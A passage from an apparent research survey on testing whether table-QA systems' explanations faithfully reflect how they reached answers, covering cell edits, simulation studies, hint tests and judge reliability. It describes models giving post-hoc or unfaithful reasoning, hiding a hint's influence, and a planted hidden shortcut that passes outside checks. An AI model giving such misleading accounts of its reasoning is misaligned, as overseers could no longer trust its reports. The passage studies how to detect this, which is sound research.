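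Wang and Liu plan two further checks that would help. They plan to ask the questions without any tables, to find out what each model already knows, and to see whether the wrong answers match the real facts. In the example, "Madrid" would suggest that the model recalled the answer, and "Oslo" that it followed the first link and remembered the rest. "Cairo" would probably be an ordinary mistake.

### Changing the cells that a system cited

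No published study appears to have altered the cells a table system cited and then checked whether its answer changed. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues and in *FREB-TQA*, people chose the relevant cells. Wang and Liu changed facts throughout a database. Wallat and colleagues described the test for documents but didn't run it. CITEBench, RSAT and ViTaB-A measure only whether the cited cells support the answer.

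The experiment would be simple to run. The system answers a question and cites its cells. A researcher then changes one cell or score at a time, starting from the original table each time, and asks again. For a system that answers 3 and cites the scores of matches 1, 3 and 6, the changes might be:

| Change | Correct answer afterwards | What another answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Match 6 (cited) from 1–0 to 1–1 | 2 | An answer of 3 suggests that the system didn't use the cited score |
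| Match 5's attendance (not cited) from 4,700 to 6,000 | 3 | Any other answer suggests that the system relied on an irrelevant cell or is unstable |
| Match 4 (not cited) from 0–0 to 1–0 | 4 | An answer of 3 suggests that the system never checked match 4 |

The change to match 4 shows that the answer to a counting question can depend on cells the system didn't cite, because a system that works properly has to check all six matches, including the ones that don't qualify. The citation is a reasonable list of supporting cells, but a complete account of what the answer depended on would have to include all twelve goals cells. That would be less helpful to a reader who wants to know which matches counted.

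Because a model's answers can vary from run to run, the researcher should ask about each version of the table several times, including the unchanged one. Real tables also often repeat information. If the match table had a column that marked clean sheets with "yes" or "no", changing match 6 to 1–1 would make the table inconsistent unless the researcher also changed that column. If the researcher changed only the score and the answer stayed at 3, the system might have used the clean-sheet column, or it might have read both and followed the column where they conflicted.

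If the answer changed with the cited cells and stayed the same when irrelevant ones changed, that would be good evidence that the system used what it cited. It wouldn't show how the system used those cells. A model that counted the three matches and one that subtracted the other three from six would both change their answer from 3 to 2 when one match was removed. The test also wouldn't show that the model chose its citations by keeping track of what it had used. If a model reads the whole table correctly, its answer will change with the cited cells even when a separate program such as TraceBack adds the citations afterwards.

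## What readers can predict and check from an explanation

The tests so far change a trace, a table or a model's weights and record what the system does. Other tests give the explanation to people, or to a language model standing in for them, and record what they can do with it. In the simplest of these tests, they rate the explanation.

### Ratings of answers

*TAPERA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for questions that need a paragraph-long answer. A planner splits the question into smaller ones, Python programs answer those from the table, and a language model writes up the results. Eight people rated answers from this system and six others on FeTaQA and on QTSumm, a similar dataset with longer answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and, separately, for comprehensiveness. A faithful answer had to be correct and contain nothing made up, and a comprehensive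 one had to include everything the question needed without irrelevant details.

TaPERA had the highest faithfulness scores, 4.18 on FeTaQA and 4.01 on QTSumm, ahead of DATER with 3.92 and 3.76. The raters scored the answers, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the scores as ratings of explanations. The definition of faithfulness does not cover how a system reached its answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed the Python programs from TaPERA, its FeTaQA score fell only to 4.11, even though it then computed its answers very differently.

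A rater who can't see how a system produced its answer can judge only whether the table supports the answer and whether the answer is convincing. If one system ran a database query and another reproduced the answer from its training data, but both wrote the same sentence, they should get the same score.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute even for these ratings. *Revisiting Automated Evaluation for Long-form Table Question Answering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces LFTQA-Eval, a set of 2,988 answers that language models wrote for questions from the same two datasets. Two students rated each answer for faithfulness and comprehensiveness, and they agreed fairly well (0.74 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). For faithfulness on FeTaQA, their ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, and 0.01 with TAPAS-Acc,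 which uses a model trained on TabFact to check the answer against the table. TAPAS-Acc also ranked TaPERA last on QTSumm, where people had ranked it first.

GPT-4o did better as a grader, with correlations of up to 0.65 on FeTaQA and 0.49 on QTSumm. It matched people's faithfulness ratings slightly better when prompted to rate comprehensiveness than when prompted to rate faithfulness. Both ratings may largely reflect a general impression of quality.

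Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing the process in one experiment. They took 77 poor answers that raters had blamed on the plan, had people rewrite the smaller questions, and ran the system again. The new answer was more faithful in 42 cases and less faithful in 15. This suggests that the plan affects the answer, but some poor answers would probably have improved on a second attempt even without the rewrite.

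### Predicting and verifying an answer

In two other tasks, a judge's responses can be scored as right or wrong. In forward simulation, the judge sees the table, the question and the explanation, and predicts the system's answer. In prediction verification, the judge also sees the answer and decides whether it is correct.

The flawed plan for the match question keeps the matches with no goals against and counts them, so a reader who follows it will predict 4. If a database carries out the plan, the system answers 4 and the prediction is right. In Chain-of-Table, the last model call may answer 3 instead, and the failed prediction shows that the answer did not follow from the steps. In verification, a reader who notices that match 4 ended 0–0 will reject an answer of 4. A clear explanation of a wrong answer can therefore help readers both predict the answer and recognize that it is wrong.

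A successful prediction is harder to interpret, because a reader who ignored the plan and counted the matches in the table would also predict 3, Chain-of-Table's answer.

### The Plan-of-SQLs studies

Nguyen and colleagues used both tasks to compare Plan-of-SQLs, which answers by running a series of small SQL queries, with text-to-SQL, DATER and Chain-of-Table. Their 32 volunteers were all computer science students. In each session, a participant chose one of the four kinds of explanation and predicted the system's verdict on ten TabFact statements. This produced 800 responses, about 200 for each method. Five language models also did the task:

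| Judge (forward simulation, TabFact) | Text-to-SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | Plan-of-SQLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.68% | 86.50% | 84.29% | 93.00% |
| GPT-4 | 75.15% | 80.04% | 79.99% | 84.89% |
| GPT-4o | 73.73% | 78.21% | 79.55% | 85.25% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.67% | 73.57% | 76.53% | 81.61% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 79.08% | 86.63% | 79.10% | 90.59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.31% | 91.38% | 84.18% | 90.59% |

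Plan-of-SQLs came first with every judge except Qwen, which did slightly better with DATER. Among the students, its lead over DATER was about 13 correct predictions in 200, a fairly small margin given that participants chose their method and could take part more than once. Those who chose Plan-of-SQLs may have been better at the task or more careful. The other three methods scored too close together to rank.

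Only language models did the verification task:

| Judge (prediction verification) | Text-to-SQL | DATER | Chain-of-Table | Plan-of-SQLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TabFact | 49.93% | 57.56% | 60.38% | 72.08% |
| GPT-4o, TabFact | 55.97% | 70.95% | 67.34% | 72.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TabFact | 55.37% | 55.43% | 61.36% | 76.74% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, TabFact | 75.30% | 77.57% | 77.08% | 78.49% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, TabFact | 71.57% | 75.49% | 79.25% | 80.01% |
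| GPT-4, WikiTableQuestions | – | 73.50% | – | 72.38% |
| GPT-4o, WikiTableQuestions | – | 73.31% | – | 74.45% |
| GPT-4o-mini, WikiTableQuestions | – | 64.58% | – | 71.93% |

Plan-of-SQLs scored highest in every case except on WikiTableQuestions with GPT-4 as the judge, where DATER was about one point ahead. The lead of Plan-of-SQLs depends heavily on the judge. On TabFact, its lead over DATER ranges from 21 points with GPT-4o-mini to less than one point with Llama.

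The three OpenAI models also ranked the four explanations of each of 707 TabFact verdicts for clarity, coherence and helpfulness. All three ranked Plan-of-SQLs best on average, with average ranks between 1.01 and 1.55. The rankings correlated with the simulation scores (0.79) and the verification scores (0.70), so Nguyen and colleagues suggest that rankings could identify useful explanations without an expensive user study. But the study compared only four methods, and much of the correlation comes from Plan-of-SQLs being first on nearly every measure.

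### How much the explanations added

The paper reports no condition in which judges saw the table and the statement without an explanation. The judges could have worked out many of the verdicts from the table, so it is hard to know how much the explanations helped.

The systems' own accuracy gives a rough baseline. A reader who ignored the explanation and always judged the statement correctly would predict the system's verdict whenever the system was right. The score would then equal the system's accuracy. GPT-3.5 is the only model for which the paper reports the TabFact accuracy of all four systems:

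| Method | System's accuracy with GPT-3.5 | Students' simulation accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 64.71% | 83.68% | 19.0 points |
| DATER | 78.01% | 86.50% | 8.5 points |
| Chain-of-Table | 80.20% | 84.29% | 4.1 points |
| Plan-of-SQLs | 78.31% | 93.00% | 14.7 points |

By this measure, text-to-SQL helped the students most, although its raw score was the lowest. The two systems in which a database gives the answer had the largest gains, as one would expect if faithful explanations make a system easier to predict. The comparison is only approximate, because the students saw a small sample of statements and probably made some mistakes of their own. They could also read SQL, unlike many users.

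The verification results look much weaker against the same baseline. A judge that called every Plan-of-SQLs answer correct would score 78.31% on TabFact if the system used GPT-3.5, or 82.70% if it used GPT-4o-mini. All three OpenAI judges scored below both figures. Llama and Qwen beat the lower figure, by less than two points, but not the higher one. Most of these judges would have scored higher by calling every answer correct, unless the sample contained unusually many errors.

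WikiTableQuestions is a better test because Plan-of-SQLs got only 55–59% of those questions right. Verification scores above 70% mean the judges could tell many right answers from wrong ones, though they may have done so by solving the questions themselves.

TabFact has only two possible verdicts, so a reader can also predict the verdict correctly while misunderstanding how the system reached it. Suppose the statement is that the team won five matches without conceding. A reader who follows the flawed plan counts four such matches, while the system counts three in its last model call. Both reject the statement, so the prediction is scored as a success.

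Nguyen and colleagues also found that three of the models made the same predictions as the students in 88–91% of cases for Plan-of-SQLs and 71–79% for text-to-SQL. They conclude that models could replace people in early evaluations. But agreement doesn't show that either judge is right. If a student and a model both judge the statement from the table, they will agree with each other and miss the same errors by the system. And with only two options, two judges who are each right 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated.

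### Useful explanations that aren't faithful

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had a model give its verdict and then explain it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, these post-hoc explanations scored 65.98% on simulation and 68.03% on verification, well below Plan-of-SQLs. The researchers attribute the lower scores to a lack of faithfulness.

Their own figures make that doubtful. In verification, the post-hoc explanations beat text-to-SQL by almost 13 points and also beat DATER and Chain-of-Table. Yet a post-hoc explanation need not describe how the model reached its answer, whereas the query displayed in text-to-SQL is guaranteed to have produced it. The post-hoc explanation may be more useful because it is in effect a second attempt at the question. In the Wildcats example, the model went through all ten games one by one. If such a check contradicts the verdict, the judge has a good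 reason to reject the verdict, however the model reached it.

The researchers also removed parts of Plan-of-SQLs to see which ones helped GPT-4o-mini verify the answers:

| Version of Plan-of-SQLs | Verification, TabFact | Verification, WikiTableQuestions | System's accuracy, TabFact | System's accuracy, WikiTableQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.74% | 71.93% | 82.70% | 59.32% |
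| Steps can have several conditions | 76.65% | 71.74% | 78.11% | 50.02% |
| Model writes the SQL without an English plan | 67.96% | 66.20% | 77.90% | 48.27% |
| Model changes the table instead of SQL | 64.19% | 66.54% | 79.84% | 27.05% |

On TabFact, replacing SQL with model calls had the largest effect, cutting verification from 76.74% to 64.19%. This fits the idea that faithful explanations are easier to check, but the replacement changed more than faithfulness. Model calls can also put errors into the intermediate tables, and the system can no longer work out from a query which cells to highlight.

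Removing the English plan lowered the TabFact score by almost nine points, even though SQL still computed the answer. The explanation became harder to read but no less faithful. Limiting each step to one condition, which is central to the design, improved accuracy but made almost no difference to verification.

The WikiTableQuestions result for the version without SQL is especially hard to interpret. That version answered 27.05% of questions correctly, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 72.95%, more than GPT-4o-mini's 66.54%.

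### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation can also give away the answer. If a trace ends with "which makes three", the reader can predict 3 without understanding the rest of the trace. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this with counterfactual simulation, where a judge reads the explanation for one question and predicts the model's answers to related ones.

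The match table shows why this is a stronger test. Suppose a system runs the spurious program described earlier and counts the matches with at least two goals scored, but explains that it counted wins without a goal conceded. A reader who relies on that explanation will predict the system's answer correctly for the original table, but not for a table where match 5 ended 1–1.

Chen and colleagues give a real example from GPT-4. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, the model said yes, because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it wasn't when asked.

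To measure how often this happens, the researchers had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied to each question. Precision is the share of those implied answers that matched the model's own answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, GPT-4's precision was 81.1% when it reasoned before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. The researchers had expected reasoning before the answer to be more informative, but found no clear difference.

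Precision also had almost no correlation (0.01) with how plausible people found the explanation. The Plan-of-SQLs studies found strong correlations, but they compared averages for whole methods. Chen and colleagues compared individual explanations of the same question, which is closer to what a user does when judging a single explanation.

Precision has no baseline either, since a reader might have guessed many of the answers without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides one. Its researchers turned rows of datasets, such as records of heart patients, into short descriptions, and asked 18 models for a yes-or-no prediction and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the answer for a similar row, once without the explanation and once with it. The two rows differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation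 achieved:

`gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)`

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models had gains of 11–37%. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is fairly good evidence that the explanations contain some information about the particular model that wrote them. But in 5–15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The task is also simpler than table question answering, because the model only has to judge a single row.

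People may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered StrategyQA questions. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the model's answer. A language model acting as judge matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, much less often than in the Plan-of-SQLs studies.

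Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. Readers can check their predictions only against the system's answers, so an explanation that lists the right filters in the wrong order would still allow perfect predictions. A failed prediction is more informative about faithfulness, provided the reader followed the explanation correctly.

### Training models to be predictable

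In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train a model to write reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first would answer if the question changed. They add a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion, and the first model reasons and answers. The second model reads that reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and training favours the version that leads to a correct prediction.

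For the match question, the trained model might write that it counts three wins without conceding a goal, but will answer 4 because the user thinks so. The answer is still wrong, but a reader knows that the model would have said 3 without the hint. The method rewards the model for disclosing the hint's influence, not for resisting it. It also penalizes the model for claiming an influence that the hint didn't have.

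With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training added about 35 points to a score that combines detecting the hint's influence with avoiding false alarms. On one set of logic problems, the second model detected 12% of the answers that a hint had changed when tested before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. The improvement carried over to some hints that the model hadn't seen in training, but much less to hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. On those, another model's score rose only from 53% to 57%.

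The benefit was much smaller when Hase and Potts replaced the hints with related questions. Predictions improved by about two points. On two of the four datasets, they improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict, not because of the reasoning, since a judge that saw only the model's original answer improved as well. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of a similar risk in training models to be consistent, because a model can score well by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

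Training can also make explanations more misleading. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested trained and untrained explanations from two Qwen models on five judges of varying ability. The untrained explanations didn't improve the judges' predictions. The trained ones helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the model's answer.

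## What an adequate evaluation would require

A reader may predict a system's answer correctly, and the table may support every line of the explanation, even though something else produced the answer. When the last step is a black box, no single test rules this out. An adequate evaluation would run several checks on the same questions:

1. State what the explanation claims to cover.
2. Recompute the answer from the displayed steps alone.
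3. Edit a step and see whether the answer follows.
4. Edit cited cells and uncited cells.
5. Count the answers that came from a fallback or a vote.
6. Report correctness separately.

Researchers have tried most of these separately, but nobody appears to have run all of them on one table system.

### Stating the claim

Testing whether an explanation is accurate requires knowing what it means, and many explanations don't make that clear. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) makes this argument about explanations that score or select parts of a model's input, as cell citations do.

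Suppose a system answers that the team won three matches without conceding, and cites the scores of matches 1, 3 and 6. The citation might mean that those cells are enough to produce the answer, which a researcher can test by deleting all the other rows. It might mean that the answer depends on those cells, which a researcher can test by deleting those three rows. Or it might mean that the system used nothing else, which is false of any system that checks all six matches. Shanklin and colleagues prove that a common measure of whether the selected input is enough and a common measure of whether the answer depends on it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that neither measure is correct in general, and that the choice between them must depend on what the explanation is used for.

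For a system that shows steps, the claim should also specify where in the process it starts and ends. For Plan-of-SQLs, it can cover everything from the first query to the answer, but for Chain-of-Table it has to stop at the last table.

### Recomputing the answer and editing the steps

A program can rerun steps written as code, but a person or a separate model has to carry out steps written in words. Whoever does this should have the table but not the system's answer or the question, because anyone who knows the question could solve it without following the steps. The flawed plan that keeps the matches with no goals against gives 4, so a system that shows this plan and answers 3 fails the check.

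Sometimes the steps don't determine an answer. In the cycling example, Chain-of-Table's last table had Italy and Spain tied, and the model answered "Italy". Such cases need a separate category, because counting them as agreement would attribute the model's choice to the steps.

Recomputing the answer from the stated steps takes little compute and catches explanations that contradict the model's answer. A matching result doesn't show that the steps produced the answer, so evaluators also need to edit the steps and check whether the answer changes. The most informative edits are counterfactual ones, which put an error into correct steps. The results should count cases where the model flags the error separately from cases where it disregards the edit without mentioning it.

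To test whether a model's written steps affect its answer, the researcher must edit them inside the system as it normally runs. Suppose a model answers first and then writes its steps. If a researcher pastes edited steps into a new prompt and asks for the answer again, the model may well follow them. That would show only that the model can use such steps, because in the original run it had already answered before it wrote any.

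Editing cells tests a different part of the claim. The edits should cover cells the explanation cites, uncited cells that matter to the answer (such as the score of match 4), and irrelevant cells.

### Fallbacks, votes and coverage

The log should record how the system produced each answer, including whether a fallback supplied it. If the system chose the answer by vote, the log should also record the tally and whether the displayed trace reached the winning answer.

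The explanations can cover only the answers produced without the fallback. Nguyen and colleagues report a fallback rate of 13.58% for Plan-of-SQLs on WikiTableQuestions, so executed steps can account for at most 86.42% of the answers. Coverage is lower still wherever a displayed sentence doesn't match its SQL query, and Nguyen and colleagues did not publish how often that happens.

A calculation shows how much a small mismatch would matter. It rests on three assumptions, none of them measured:

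- Each displayed sentence matches its SQL query 97% of the time.
- Mismatches occur independently of one another.
- Every question takes three steps.

The chance that all three sentences match is then 0.97³, or about 91.3%. Multiplying by the share of answers without a fallback gives the coverage:

`0.8642 × 0.97³ ≈ 0.789`

About 79% of the answers would have an explanation that matches every step the database ran. The independence assumption matters little. If the mismatches all fell in the same questions, coverage would be about 84%, and if no question had more than one mismatch, it would be just under 79%. The number of steps and the match rate matter more. With six steps, coverage falls to 72%. With three steps and a match rate of 90%, it falls to 63%.

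People could measure the match rate by comparing a random sample of sentences with their queries.

### Correctness as a separate result

A single score that combines accuracy and faithfulness can hide a failure in either. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, two experts labelled 1,183 reasoning traces from four models. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers to be unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 traces with wrong answers to be faithful. Traces with correct answers were faithful more often (77% against 48%), but an evaluator could not infer one property from the other in a particular case.

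Han and colleagues found a weak link, with a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31). This interval is compatible with no relationship or a modest one. The link looks stronger in FaithCoT-Bench, perhaps because the two studies define faithfulness differently. The experts in FaithCoT-Bench had to judge from the text, where bad reasoning and unfaithful reasoning can look alike.

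An evaluation should still report accuracy, because a designer can make explanations more faithful by accepting less accurate answers. When Somov and colleagues forced answers to follow from the steps, accuracy on TabFact fell sharply.

### Known cases

A faithfulness test needs positive and negative controls, just as a new medical test needs samples from people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. The positive control should be a system whose steps certainly produce the answer, such as an executed program with no fallback and no vote. The negative controls should be systems whose steps certainly do not produce the answer.

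The match table allows a planted shortcut that is easy to miss. A system displays the correct query, which counts wins without a goal conceded, but secretly counts the matches with more than 4,000 spectators. Both counts are 3. Another negative control is a model that reads the table properly, answers, and only then writes the query. The checks would give these answers:

| System | Original table | Query edited to drop the condition about winning (implies 4) | Match 6 changed to 1–1 (implies 2) | Match 5's attendance cut to 3,900 (implies 3) |
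|---|---|---|---|---|
| A database runs the displayed query | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden count of large crowds | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Model answers, then writes the query | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

All three systems pass recomputation on the original table, since the displayed query returns 3. Either change to the table exposes the crowd count. But the model that writes its query after answering responds correctly to both changes, and only editing the query exposes it. An evaluation without that edit would give it a perfect score.

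Real systems are more likely to take a shortcut on some questions than on all of them. A useful extra control would therefore be a system that uses the hidden count on, say, 30% of questions and runs the displayed query on the rest. The evaluation should give this system a faithfulness score of about 70%. If the score is 95%, the evaluation can't measure partial faithfulness, even if it correctly identifies systems that are always or never faithful.

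### Whether the measures pass such tests

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) proposed scoring faithfulness measures by their "diagnosticity", the probability that a measure ranks two explanations correctly when one is known to be more faithful than the other.

Such pairs are hard to find. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made them by changing the facts available to a model, usually by adding false ones to its prompt. For example, one version of a model is given the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

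In a test of seven measures on two models and four tasks, no measure beat 0.5, the score expected from guessing, in all eight cases. The measure that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 on fact-checking with one model and 0.28 with the other. The most reliable measure, which checks that rewording the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, scored significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight cases.

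These results are reason for caution, but they probably make the measures look worse than they are. The models didn't always learn the planted facts. For a task on analogies between capitals and countries, the supposedly faithful explanation was more natural to the models than the unfaithful one less than half the time, so some of the labels may be wrong. The formula also counts a tie as a failure, and yes-or-no measures often give both explanations the same verdict. Ties make a measure uninformative, but they don't show that it favors the unfaithful explanation. Cutting the reasoning short scored only 0.03 as a yes-or-no measure but 0.75 when the researchers used the change in the model's probabilities.

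The study also evaluates some measures on a property they don't test. Its pairs of explanations test whether the text gives the right reason, but edits to a chain of thought test whether the text affected the answer. A model with a false fact in its prompt might answer "no" whichever explanation it reads, and an edit test should then give the same result for both.

FaithCoT-Bench uses the experts' labels as its known cases and tests eleven detection methods against them. The best method had a language model read the whole trace and judge its faithfulness. Its F1 score averaged 62 out of 100 over 16 combinations of model and dataset. A method that inserts mistakes into the reasoning averaged 45, and random guessing averaged 32. The best method did much worse on some models, scoring between 42 and 55 on traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

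The judge's lead is hard to interpret because the experts couldn't see how the models produced their answers either. They relied on visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A judge that reads the same text can use the same signs, but an edit test would be marked wrong for correctly detecting a shortcut if the trace looked sound to the experts. The benchmark is good evidence of which methods reproduce expert opinion but weaker evidence of which ones detect unfaithfulness.

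A table system can avoid much of this difficulty because its designer can write the crowd-counting shortcut in code and know exactly what produced every answer.

### Checking the judges

Some of the checks need a judge, for instance to decide whether a model openly rejected an edit. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, tested three language models in that role on 450 mathematics solutions in which people had marked every step correct. They replaced one step in each solution with an illogical one. (By "faithfulness" they mean that the steps are valid and complete, not that they produced the answer.)

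The judges flagged 88–94% of the altered solutions, but they also flagged 40–55% of the unaltered ones. The best judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged 94.2% of the altered solutions and 40.4% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, if one solution in ten contained an error, about four in five of its flags would be false alarms. A test with only altered solutions would not have measured these false alarms.

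The judges were also poor at detecting missing steps. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle of the solutions, the judges still rated the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness on average. This is a serious weakness when checking whether a trace leaves out something that shaped the answer.

The choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of scoring the traces from Young's earlier hint tests. Overall, the share of traces judged to acknowledge the hint was 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4, 74.4% by the phrase search alone, and 82.6% by the phrase search and vote combined. The models' rankings also changed. Of the 12 models, Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful by the combined method but seventh by Claude's judgement, while OLMo-3.1-32B was ninth by the combined method and third by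 Claude's.

Raw agreement between judges can be misleading too. For the professor's hint, Claude and the combined method agreed on 56.5% of cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.06, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range of results.

A range shows that judges disagree, but human labels are needed to determine which of them is right. In *Lie to Me*, Young used agreement between the classifiers instead of hand labels, but agreement can't reveal an error that the classifiers share. Han and colleagues compared their judge with 1,035 decisions by eight graduate students and reported confidence intervals for the agreement. A table evaluation should do the same with its own material, and should use programs instead of judges wherever possible, such as for checking whether two numbers are equal.

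### Noise and sample size

A model may change its answer even when its input is unchanged. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) lists randomness in text generation among the hidden influences on a model's decision, and treats the result for a single example as noisy. A researcher should therefore also rerun the unedited questions. If 6% of answers change on a plain rerun and 7% change after an edit to an irrelevant cell, the edit probably had almost no effect. Without the reruns, the 7% would look like evidence that the model relied on the irrelevant cell.

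Han and colleagues, Young, and Somov and colleagues all set the models' temperature to zero, so a model always picks its most probable next token. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but it doesn't measure the random variation that sampling introduces. If the deployed system samples its answers, the evaluation should sample them too.

With a small sample, a chance difference between systems can look real. If a system follows 40 of 50 edits, the score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. With 800 of 1,000 edits, the interval narrows to about 77–82%. WikiTableQuestions has about ten questions per table, and errors on the same table may have the same cause, so the effective sample may be smaller than the number of questions. The interval can account for this if it is calculated by resampling whole tables.

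Uncertainty in the match rate also makes the coverage figure uncertain. Suppose people checked 300 sentences and found that 291 (97%) matched their queries. The interval for the match rate would be about 94.4–98.4%, so coverage with three steps would be between 73% and 82%.

A narrow interval accounts only for sampling error. Young's two main estimates describe the same traces, but their intervals, 81.9–83.3% and 68.8–70.6%, don't overlap. More data would narrow each interval without closing the gap between the estimates.

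### When only the output is visible

With a closed model, outsiders can recompute answers from the displayed steps, edit the table, plant hints, rerun questions and measure accuracy. They usually can't edit the model's own reasoning. Han and colleagues note that some providers verify a digital signature on it, which hinders tampering. Outsiders also can't see gradients, hidden votes or fallbacks unless the provider discloses them.

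Because of these limits, a contradiction or a wrong response to a table edit can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing these checks doesn't show that it is faithful. As Jia and colleagues point out, transcripts alone can't establish that an answer depends on the reasoning, because testing this requires changing the reasoning. A model could write its query after answering and still pass every check available from outside.

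A company that builds a table system around a closed model can run checks that a user of the finished product can't. In Chain-of-Table, the company's own code passes the last table to the final model call, so the company can edit that table and check whether the answer changes to match. It can also log every fallback and vote. An auditor should ask for this access.

### Whether usefulness is enough

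Nguyen and colleagues measured usefulness instead of faithfulness, and there is a broader case for doing so. Someone who wants to know whether the team won three matches needs a quick way to check the count, and a list of scores provides one even if the system did not use the list to produce its answer.

The argument fails when the reader uses the explanation to learn about the system. A developer might remove a faulty step and find that the errors continue, because that step never affected the answers. A clinician might accept a diagnosis because the explanation cites relevant symptoms, even though the model relied on something else. Average usefulness also hides individual failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports overall gains, but it also reports highly misleading explanations.

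Another objection, found in Jacovi and Goldberg, is that full faithfulness is unattainable, so researchers can report only degrees of it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes validating faithfulness measures as an open problem, so even the degrees are uncertain. The objection is right about complete accounts of a language model's computation.

The argument for scoring an explanation's faithfulness by degree is less convincing for a narrower claim, such as that a database ran the displayed queries and returned the displayed answer. A log can show whether this is true for each question, and an evaluation can report the share of questions for which it is. That share is easier to interpret than a score of 0.8 for a single explanation, and the individual results show users which answers to treat with caution. Designers shouldn't be able to use the opacity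 of neural networks as an excuse for a missing log.

### Which uses need which standard

| Use | What the explanation must get right | Most important checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one answer | The cited cells support it | Grounding and correctness |
| Reusing the method on another table | The displayed steps produced the answer and suit the question | Recomputation, step edits, a warning for each fallback |
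| Finding and fixing a fault | The account includes the part that caused the error | Step edits, cell edits, full logs |
| Justifying a decision about a person | The stated factors are the ones that counted, with no important one missing | Edits to cited and uncited cells, hint tests |
| Comparing systems | The scores reflect real differences in faithfulness | Known cases, confidence intervals, more than one judge |

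Credit decisions show how an explanation's use can determine the standard it must meet. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues note that the regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the rules in 2026, but the requirement for accurate reasons remains.

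If a lender used a table system to assess applicants' records, editing cells would therefore matter more than editing steps. Changing the income and debt figures that the refusal notice names would test whether they affected the decision. Changing fields it doesn't name, such as a postcode, would test whether it left something out. Each applicant needs an accurate account of their own refusal, so a high average score would not be enough. Plausible reasons that the records support would not be enough either, even if the applicant found them helpful. If a fallback made the decision, the lender can't give the displayed steps as the reason.
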